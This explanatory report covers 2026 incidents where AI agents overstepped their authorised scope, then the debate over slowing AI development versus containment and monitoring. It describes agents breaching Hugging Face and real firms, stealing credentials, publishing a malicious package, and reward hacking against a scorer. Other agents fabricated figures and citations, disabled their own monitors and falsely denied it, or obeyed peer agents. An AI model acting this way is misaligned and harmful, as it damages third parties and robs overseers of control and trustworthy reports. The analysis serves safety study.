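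In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one part of one system to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. According to OpenAI's report, they ran code on 41 production systems, took complete control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging, and copied some private test data into public datasets. One agent changed a private code repository and proposed the change for adoption, but the change never reached the live product. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13.

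Along the way, the agents also took over an application that a customer ran on the cloud service Modal, and stored stolen material in a user's account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. The harm to Hugging Face is less clear. The agents seem to have taken little data compared with what they could access, but the company had to replace credentials and reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported.

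The agents also attacked OpenAI's internal systems. Shutting down an agent does not remove what it has stored elsewhere, and on July 19, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the shared service.

### Why they attacked Hugging Face

The first explanation, which Fortune (2026) reported in July, was that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions to the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things."

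METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face for a different reason, mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. By its account, within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also read the record of their actions to see whether they had used the intended flaw. They spent the following days looking for a way to make cheating look legitimate.

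OpenAI had never installed that second check. An agent could have submitted the flag on the first night and received full marks, so the attack could not have raised its score.

METR used AI agents to label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
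| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever was there | 44 |
| Carrying out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Around 60% of these agents were mainly after the scorer, and around 30% were mainly after solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI's own summary puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. Both are reward hacking, but the difference matters for preventing a repeat, because an agent that only wants the answer has a reason to stop when it finds one. Many of these agents already had their flags days before they attacked Hugging Face.

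They also noted that they were outside their authorized scope. "The user only authorizes target server," one wrote. Another acknowledged this, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These passages are better evidence of what produced the behavior than the PocketOS agent's apology in the last section, because the models generated them before acting, but they may still leave out part of the explanation.

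The second quotation suggests that agents often accepted goals from each other with little suspicion, which a test of a single agent would miss. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because its task did not cover Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. This resembles prompt injection, but the misleading instruction came from a fellow agent instead of an outsider.

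### Restraint, concealment and the limits of the evidence

A few agents held back. One recognized the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's machines but chose not to, although it continued with the rest of the attack. A third proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, but dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access). METR found that ethical concerns like these rarely changed what the agents did.

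No agent in METR's records tried to alert a person. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered doing so. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Others saw no obvious way to contact anyone and didn't look for one.

The agents put more effort into concealment. In at least 96 transcripts, around 7%, agents deliberately produced false results. All the examples METR saw were small experiments aimed at a scorer that the agents imagined. Attempts to deceive people were rare and fairly weak. In one of the clearest, an agent attached a harmless-sounding description to a malicious change in Hugging Face's code.

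METR acknowledges that it may have missed things. Its three researchers had far too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyze it. The model's analysis contained mistakes and sometimes reflected the viewpoint of the agent it was describing. The researchers could not rule out that the model had misled them. OpenAI also set the dates of the investigation and could remove confidential information, though METR states that nothing else important to the conclusions was withheld. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

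The number of messages and the quoted passages are therefore more reliable evidence than the percentages about motive. The investigators did not examine whether this behavior was part of a wider pattern or how well OpenAI responded.

### The delay at OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to discover the problem earlier. The table combines the dates in its two accounts.

| Date in 2026 | What came to light | What OpenAI did |
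|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet | Let the problem continue; the leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp its significance |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym and the board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 4–5 | The shared service crashed, and investigators found that agents had taken administrator control | Took it offline, fixed the flaw it knew about, and resumed tests on July 7 |
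| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a breach by an unidentified AI agent | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts | Started an investigation and began stopping the tests |
| July 20–21 | Credentials in the agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced | Told Hugging Face, then the public |

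OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably responsible for the Hugging Face breach nine days after the first intrusion on July 11. This was about eight weeks after the internal team's observation in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to a faster response.

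The June alert is the hardest to excuse, because by then, two weeks before the breach, responders had connected the test, the message board and the unusual traffic. Yet OpenAI writes that the board's existence was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response in early July. What the responders knew about the board did not reach the people who decided whether to restart the tests.

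The discovery was partly luck. The July 19 alert came from the agents' separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. If they had stopped after Hugging Face shut them out, OpenAI might have taken longer to connect them to that breach. Hugging Face had caught the intrusion and reported it to the police without knowing who was behind it. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

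OpenAI stopped using the research model on July 25 and delayed some of its largest training runs.

### Anthropic's models and three real organizations

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained access to a real organization's systems.

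All six runs used tests from Irregular, an outside company that builds them for AI developers. Claude's task was to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. The environment did have internet access, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other.

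In four of the runs, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target and attacked the real company instead. It took credentials and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of live data, which Anthropic considers the most serious harm of the three incidents. The model did not stop in any of the four runs, although its reasoning eventually identified the company as real in each. In two of them, it then concluded that the company must be part of the exercise.

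Claude Mythos 5 wrote a malicious software package and published it on a public registry from which programmers download code. It needed an email address to open an account there, and first tried several ways of getting money to buy a phone number for the email signup. These failed, but it found an email provider that didn't require a number. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used the company's credentials to get further into its systems.

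Early in that run, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay." It then dismissed the concern, partly because it took the date on the machines, 2026, as proof that somebody had staged the scene. This may be because its training data ended earlier, which can make a later date seem suspicious.

The third model, an internal research model and the newest of the three, behaved best. It failed to reach its fictional target, scanned around 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. Later it noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account unconnected to the exercise, concluded the target was real, and stopped without being told to. Anthropic admits it should have stopped sooner, but this is the clearest example in these cases of an agent correcting itself. Anthropic thinks newer models may respond better, but warns that three incidents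 with different tasks are not a controlled comparison.

The earliest incident dates from April and went undetected for about three months, until Anthropic began a review on July 23 and found all three incidents by the following day. On July 27 it notified the two organizations it could reach, neither of which had noticed anything, and it published its account on July 30.

Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because its models had false information about where they were. This fairly describes how each incident began. Anthropic also writes that the models that kept going after recognizing a real system did so because they assumed it was part of the challenge, but by its own account only two of the four Opus runs contain that reasoning.

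### Simple questions and unwanted methods

The agents in these tests had orders to break into something. In other cases, the task was ordinary research.

Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes six more incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September. While answering routine questions about earnings in a California county, one model found an exposed access key and used it without permission. When it still couldn't find the figures, it invented them and attributed them to a legitimate source. Another agent had to name lakes larger than five million square meters and cite a web page. It had the right answer but no page to cite, so it uploaded its answer to the internet and cited that.

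The lakes case did little damage because the answer was correct. But a user who relied on the invented earnings figures could have made a real mistake, and the citation would have made them less likely to check. Engadget also reports that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly added instructions for its future versions on how to hide mistakes or odd behavior from testers. This is more worrying than most of the concealment METR found, because it was aimed at people.

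Outsiders have discovered some cases by studying public records. On September 23, the research organization Transluce reported that agents gathering information for ordinary tasks had tried to exploit flaws at three providers of public data. Exame's *Agentes de IA tentam driblar proteções do 'Google Maps' chinês* (2026) names the providers as the University of New Mexico's digital library, the website Data USA and an Australian health statistics agency. Transluce saw no successful attempts, but its records were incomplete. It linked part of the activity to agents that researchers had previously attributed to OpenAI.

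A similar investigation led to Tencent, the Chinese technology company. Between September 28 and October 8, agents on its cloud tried to find out which entrance most visitors to Chengdu Zoo use. They also sought similar information about parks, museums and hospitals. Amap, a map service owned by Alibaba, displays this information but blocks automated access, and the agents kept looking for a way around the block.

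A loose group of researchers called Swarmchasers counted 2,818 attempts. Most returned an error, a login page or nothing at all, according to The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour*. The group found no evidence that the agents had defeated Amap's main protections, but a few attempts returned real data. In one case, according to TechRadar's *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'*, the agents used another company's key, and the researchers could not tell who paid for the requests.

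In a preliminary report on October 4, while the agents were still active, Swarmchasers suspected Tencent's own Hunyuan models but warned that anyone can rent cloud servers. Tencent confirmed on October 16 that the agents came from its tests, but it had been evaluating other companies' models. According to The Indian Express, this was apparently the first such admission by a major Chinese company. The newspaper also considers the behavior less serious than the Hugging Face attack or an Anthropic agent's fake homicide tip.

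Neither Tencent nor Swarmchasers found any coordination among the agents. The message board at OpenAI made its agents much more capable, but an agent evidently doesn't need one to exceed its authorized scope. It may be enough to ask the agent for information that only a protected site displays, as Tencent seems to have done in its tests.

Swarmchasers also exchanged messages with the agents while they were running, and invited a New York Times reporter to question them. Thorbecke reports in *Rogue Chinese AI really wants to go to the zoo* that the agents said they were trying to answer users' questions as accurately as possible. This explanation fits the recorded attempts, though an explanation given on request is weak evidence. Rowan Howard-Jones, one of the researchers, compared the problem to asking an agent for a bank balance and forgetting to provide the login. She argued that the agent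 should come back and ask for the login, not hack the bank.

### Agents that switched off their monitors

Two cases in October occurred during everyday programming inside OpenAI. In the first, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol had been told not to send messages while it searched the company's workplace chat. On October 3, while repairing a testing system, it treated that instruction as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the security team.

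In the second case, a GPT-6 Astra agent was moving a program and removed its monitoring so that the result would match a reference version. It then told the programmer it had not removed anything. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* dates the incident to October 6, while ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) says it was discovered that day. OpenAI disclosed both cases on October 20, along with several others in which agents had started software with monitoring switched off.

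Neither outlet mentions any further damage. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, and each read a routine instruction as permission to weaken them. OpenAI says it does not yet have a "satisfying explanation". It is examining whether the models follow instructions too zealously or have a particular tendency to evade monitoring.

Overeagerness could explain why the agents weakened the monitors, but it doesn't explain the false denial well. The denial resembles a problem ordinary users often complain about, in which agents report work they never did. The agent may have been careless about the truth in general, with no special interest in escaping oversight, but the published details aren't enough to tell.

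### Setting, internet access and delay

In the table, "unintended" internet access means containment had failed or somebody had set it up wrongly. Where access was intended, the agent had permission to browse but went beyond its authorized scope. Only one row involves ordinary work. This may reflect where people look more than where agents misbehave, because developers keep detailed records of their tests, while few outsiders can see what agents do inside a business.

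| Case | Setting | Internet access | Who noticed first | First known action to company's disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first message board | Training | Mostly unintended | OpenAI | May 12 to August |
| Hugging Face | Test | Unintended | Hugging Face | July 11 to July 21 |
| Three organizations breached by Claude | Test | Unintended | Anthropic | April to July 30 |
| County earnings and lakes | Test | Apparently intended | OpenAI | Start unknown; disclosed in September |
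| Three public data providers | Unclear | Unclear | Transluce | Start unknown; Transluce published on September 23 |
| Chengdu Zoo | Test | Apparently intended | Swarmchasers | September 28 to October 16 |
| Weakened monitors | Ordinary work at OpenAI | Not a factor | OpenAI | October 3 to October 20 |

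## The view that development should slow down

The incidents of 2026 convinced some of the people who build AI agents that they are building them too fast. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Agents are gaining ability faster than developers can verify their behavior.
2. A more able agent does more damage when it pursues the wrong thing.
3. AI does a growing share of the work of building AI, which speeds up the gains.
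4. Competition prevents any one company from slowing down alone.
5. Companies and governments should therefore agree on a slower pace.

Amodei (2026) gives the best-known version of this view in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had long thought that Anthropic could compete and still be careful, but writes that he changed his mind because of the attack on Hugging Face and the speed of AI's progress since the summer, which he attributes mainly to AI's help in building its successors.

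### How well the premises hold up

METR's time horizons are strong evidence that agents are becoming more capable, but there is less evidence that verification is falling further behind. OpenAI and Anthropic each took weeks or months to discover what their agents had done, so both were checking them poorly, but a few cases don't establish that the problem is getting worse.

The premise about damage comes from an older argument. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Even without a built-in survival instinct, the robot has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, argues more generally that having more control helps with almost any goal, so an agent that chooses its own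 intermediate steps may well seek it. Hinton also worries that copies of a digital model can share what they learn much faster than people can.

The Hugging Face attack partly fits this argument. Most of the agents whose reasoning METR labeled sought shared infrastructure or credentials, mainly as a means to something else. But some agents gave up their own runs to help the group, protecting a shared goal rather than themselves.

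Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded in February that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes good test results less reassuring. The report was finished before the incidents in the last section came to light.

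The main evidence on AI building AI is METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up. The speedup is large, but it isn't yet a runaway process, which would require each generation of AI to speed up progress again. In November, Amodei said that AI could not yet build its successor without people but might be able to "in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

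The premise about competition describes a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) points out. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a company gains 100 points if it wins the race and loses 1,000 if there is a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe is 4% if two rival companies both slow down, 7% if only one does, and 10% if neither does. Companies moving at the same speed are equally likely to win, and a company that races alone always wins. The table gives one company's average result.

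| | Its rival slows down | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It slows down | 10 | −70 |
| It races | 30 | −50 |

Racing is better for the company whatever its rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get −50, although both could have had 10 by slowing down together. An agreement that each could verify would solve the problem.

However, the dilemma depends on what the companies believe. If they scored a catastrophe at −2,000 points, slowing down would be better whatever the rival did (−30 rather than −40, or −140 rather than −150), and they would need no agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed work unilaterally this year. Companies can evidently slow down despite competition, but doing so puts them at a disadvantage, and this may limit how long they are willing to do it.

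### A slower pace or a halt

People who use the phrase "pacing the frontier" want quite different things. The phrase comes from a public letter of July 28, 2026. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including senior executives, had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A copy of the list shows that 267 of the first 1,134 signed anonymously (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The letter asks the US government to back international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development, including technical methods and rules. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down now (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*), so an employee who opposed any slowdown in 2026 could have signed it.

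Amodei's September essay goes further, because he wants companies to slow down already. He proposes three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside experts the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
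- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that they were "a great idea" and promised to do the same (Reece, *Pacing the frontier*, 2026). He had already discussed a voluntary pause with rival laboratories at a staff meeting (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026). Governments were less enthusiastic. President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times described the plan as a way to hold China back (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

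On November 30, both companies made more specific proposals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), companies would have to assess risks before training a model, using it internally, or selling it. The speed limit would be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to develop the next one.

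Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, are more concerned with how capable AI eventually becomes. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they propose limits on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, they reason that even an AI with perfectly good values could escape human control if it became too intelligent for people to understand. The limits would rise as safety techniques and people's abilities improved, and a laboratory would need to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. OpenAI would leave this to an agreement among laboratories, whereas Amodei wants the law to decide. OpenAI does not specify where the first limit should be or what happens to a laboratory that ignores it.

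Neither company wants to stop. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country. If so, his only objection is that nobody can arrange such a pause.

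Others want a halt. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that slowing to 50 isn't enough and the driver needs to stop. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then negotiate an international slowdown. But if China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing.

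Russell and Hinton are somewhere between these positions. Both signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. Such a ban would still allow companies to sell agents that book flights and write code.

### What the companies stopped

According to Axios, Altman had said by the end of July that the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause model training. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety, and *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that it was slowing releases too. OpenAI paused again in September, which Altman and Brockman said came "at a real competitive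 cost". At the end of that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope.

The table shows how limited these pauses were. The details of OpenAI's August pause come from its *Path to Astra*, and the details of Anthropic's come from its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

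| Company and date | What it stopped or delayed | What went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks; its largest planned training run until August 28 | Launch of GPT-6 Astra in early September |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests; riskier training tasks for several weeks | Launch of Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 |
| OpenAI, late September | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Programming by other agents inside the company in early October |
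| OpenAI, late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Work on GPT-6.2 Astra, which outsiders have since tested |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model, by at least six weeks; general release of some newer models | Smaller research projects |

Anthropic says no incident caused its November delay. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, which is shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone. As of early December, it planned to begin pretraining in January, or later if it was not satisfied with its progress on security.

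Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders can't verify the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and Anthropic decides when the work is good enough to continue. The company had already told prospective investors about the delay in a filing on October 26. The filing is some evidence that the delay was real, because a false statement there would carry legal risk. The 14-day wait is harder to check because it does not apply to safety research, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety.

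### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are supposed to solve this problem. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the most developed. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR may object to these publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risks, needs permission to publish.

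METR has already produced useful results, including an estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's work. But in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that six people can audit a whole laboratory. Large banks, by contrast, have teams of resident examiners who follow procedures established over decades. Employee-level access also gives the six people as many documents to read as an employee has, and the incidents of 2026 suggest that important warnings can get lost among them.

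Another difficulty is that evaluators may not be independent, since the companies choose them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for an evaluation by the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

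OpenAI was slower to put its promise into practice. In October it was still finalizing contracts with assessors, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a copy of a CNBC report. It had also just dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Evaluators who can't talk freely with staff will have trouble learning what the documents leave out.

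### From today's agents to stronger ones

In September 2026, Amodei accepted that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But he feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with a similar level of misalignment could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

This worry is not based on a calculation, and it depends heavily on the assumption that misalignment stays similar as ability grows. Developers might correct the misalignment before agents become more capable. In Anthropic's three incidents, the newest model behaved best. OpenAI had also trained its research model to persist and to collaborate, and it could change that training. If behavior improves along with ability, the attack is a poor guide to what later agents will do.

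Supporters of a slowdown argue that developers still train agents toward whatever earns a higher score, and that more capable agents are better at finding unintended ways to earn it. Better behavior in tests is also hard to interpret if models can tell when they are being tested. The argument for a slowdown doesn't require certainty that misalignment will persist. For example, a one in ten chance of $300 billion in damage would mean an expected loss of $30 billion, which could justify a costly delay. But nobody knows whether one in ten is the right number, and a large enough imagined disaster can make almost any precaution look worthwhile.

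The incidents are probably decent evidence about the next generation or two of AI agents, which developers will train in similar ways, but much weaker evidence about superintelligence. They therefore support careful checks between generations more strongly than a permanent ban.

### What the extra time would buy

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because nobody could explain what to do with the time. The models of 2023 could barely act as agents, so studying their misbehavior would have been like studying human psychology through "experiments on bacteria". He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two of work on alignment (making models pursue what people intend) could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express'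 *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the extra time would also go to more careful operations, more testing, and more interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

This argument can also be used against slowing down. If researchers learn more from today's models than they did from those of 2023, they should learn even more from next year's, which is a reason to build those soon. Amodei can answer that pacing still allows new models but gives researchers longer to study each one before it helps to build the next. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, similarly argues that developers need enough time at every stage to make the next one safe, and that AI that helps with alignment research can reduce the time they need.

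Waiting periods would delay development by less than Amodei hopes unless they were long. Häggström supposes for the sake of argument that runaway self-improvement would pass through six more generations of Claude before reaching a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months, which is close to the extra year or two that Amodei wants. The real delay would be shorter than these totals because researchers could continue working with the previous model during each wait.

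The waiting period is more useful for limiting an extremely fast process. Even if a new generation took no time to build, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait would allow at most 4.

It is also unclear how much the pauses so far have improved alignment. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to security, monitoring and similar work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. These changes should make its models harder to steal and misbehavior by its agents easier to detect, but they are much weaker evidence that the next model will have the right goals. OpenAI's agents switched off their monitors in October, after the company's summer and September pauses, though a few weeks was hardly long enough to solve the problem.

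Lifland thinks even Amodei's year or two is far too short. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. thezvi objects that Amodei hasn't explained why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely or how it would find out that it was wrong, and without those explanations, Amodei's promise to stop gives little assurance.

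An international agreement to slow AI development would need a way to measure progress. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares AI with nuclear weapons. The test ban treaty of 1963 left out underground tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. Later treaties limited missiles, which satellites could count. But a data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

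OpenAI has suggested measuring a model's perplexity, or how well it predicts the next word of a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. Amodei welcomed this as a step toward a common measure. However, according to Diario TI, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its figures with internal code that outsiders can't check. Embedded evaluators might be able to check such figures at American companies, but a treaty with China would require similar access to Chinese laboratories.

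## The view that containment and monitoring are enough

Opponents of a slowdown don't deny that the incidents of 2026 were serious. They argue that the breaches came from faults in how companies set up and watched their agents, and that companies can fix those faults while development continues.

Jensen Huang made this case most forcefully while he was chief executive of Nvidia, the dominant supplier of the chips that train and run AI models. He resigned on November 12, 2026, over personal matters unrelated to this debate (Reuters' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom*, 2026). In an October interview with Fortune, he said, "I'm willing to accept no incidents of cybersecurity." According to NDTV, he added that stronger containment and monitoring could have prevented every incident so far. That month he also told reporters in Paris that capability and safety were the same goal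 and that he saw no reason to slow down (Mediafax's *Șeful Nvidia spune că liderii din industria inteligenței artificiale trebuie să fie*, citing AFP).

### Faults that engineers can fix

Dina (2026) reports in *'Don't ship the product'* that Huang, on Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast on September 23, described the Hugging Face attack as two engineering problems. One was containment, because he said the testers should have isolated the agents properly. The other was alignment, which he explained as telling software which ways of reaching its goal are off limits.

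As a first step for agents at work, *Segurança de agentes de IA é problema de engenharia solucionável* (2026) proposes removing all permissions and then granting only those each task needs. Security engineers call this least privilege. Under it, the agent that rebooked the flight to Chicago might see one day of the traveler's calendar and spend up to $150. It could not buy a first-class ticket to Tokyo or read ten years of email.

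The table applies Huang's argument to five of the incidents.

| Incident | Fault in the setup | A control aimed at that fault |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Sandboxes shared a service, and agents could reach the internet | Sandboxes with no route to each other or the internet |
| Three organizations breached by Claude | A misunderstanding left internet access on | A check of the connection before each test |
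| PocketOS database | The agent could delete live data | Permission to read only |
| Weakened monitors at OpenAI | Agents could switch off their own monitoring | Monitoring that agents cannot change |
| Chengdu Zoo | No clear fault, since the agents needed to browse | Unclear |

The first four rows support Huang. The faults are ordinary, and fixing them would cost very little compared with training a model.

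The zoo is a harder case because, even under least privilege, an agent's permissions may allow more than it is authorized to do. The agent has to search the web to find out which entrance most visitors use, and the same access lets it try to get around a website's block. The developer then depends on Huang's second remedy, telling the agent what is off limits. OpenAI had done this in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, but many agents knowingly went beyond their instructions.

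Huang may be right that alignment is an engineering problem, but engineers haven't solved it yet. Sam Altman told Fortune, "I believe no lab has solved alignment," according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*.

### Two layers of protection

On September 28, Nvidia released the Open Agent Safety Platform, which is based on Huang's approach. Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*, describes its two parts. OpenShell puts an agent in an isolated environment and restricts its files, tools, networks and credentials. Sentry watches the agent from separate processors and, according to Nvidia, can stop it within milliseconds if it tries to leave that environment. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, said the platform "could have stopped the breach" at Hugging Face if laboratories had used it in their tests early on. This is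 plausible, but Nvidia is selling the platform, and nobody can rerun the breach to test the claim.

Sentry's speed would be useful, since the PocketOS agent deleted the database in nine seconds. But Sentry acts when an agent tries to cross the boundary set for it, and that agent had permission to delete the data. For Sentry to stop the deletion, someone would have had to set a tighter boundary first.

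The reason for using both layers is that each can catch some of what the other misses. Suppose agents carry out N tasks and attempt something harmful outside their authorized scope in a fraction a of them. Containment fails to block a fraction f of these attempts, and monitoring misses a fraction m of those that get through. The expected number of harmful incidents is

E = N × a × f × m

In a million tasks with a = 1/1,000, f = 1/100 and m = 1/10, the agents make 1,000 attempts, ten get past containment, and monitoring misses one of those ten. If companies delegate ten times as many tasks under the same controls, they should expect ten incidents. The controls therefore have to improve as fast as delegation grows just to keep the number of incidents constant, and even that would not meet Huang's standard of zero incidents.

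The formula also assumes that a failure of containment doesn't make the monitor more likely to fail. But if an agent escapes and switches off its monitor, m is effectively 1 and the monitor adds no protection. This is a good reason to run the monitor on separate hardware, as Nvidia proposes.

### Speed with conditions

Huang told CBS News, "We should go as fast as we can ..." He said a company shouldn't release a product it can't control. He told Klein that if laboratories can't contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down." He told Bloomberg that he would stop selling chips to a developer of unsafe AI, though he would talk to the company first (The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI*).

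Huang supports outside safety auditors, so his position is closer to Amodei's than their public quarrel suggests. But he sees little need for new rules. "We have lots of laws and regulations. Apply it," he said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*.

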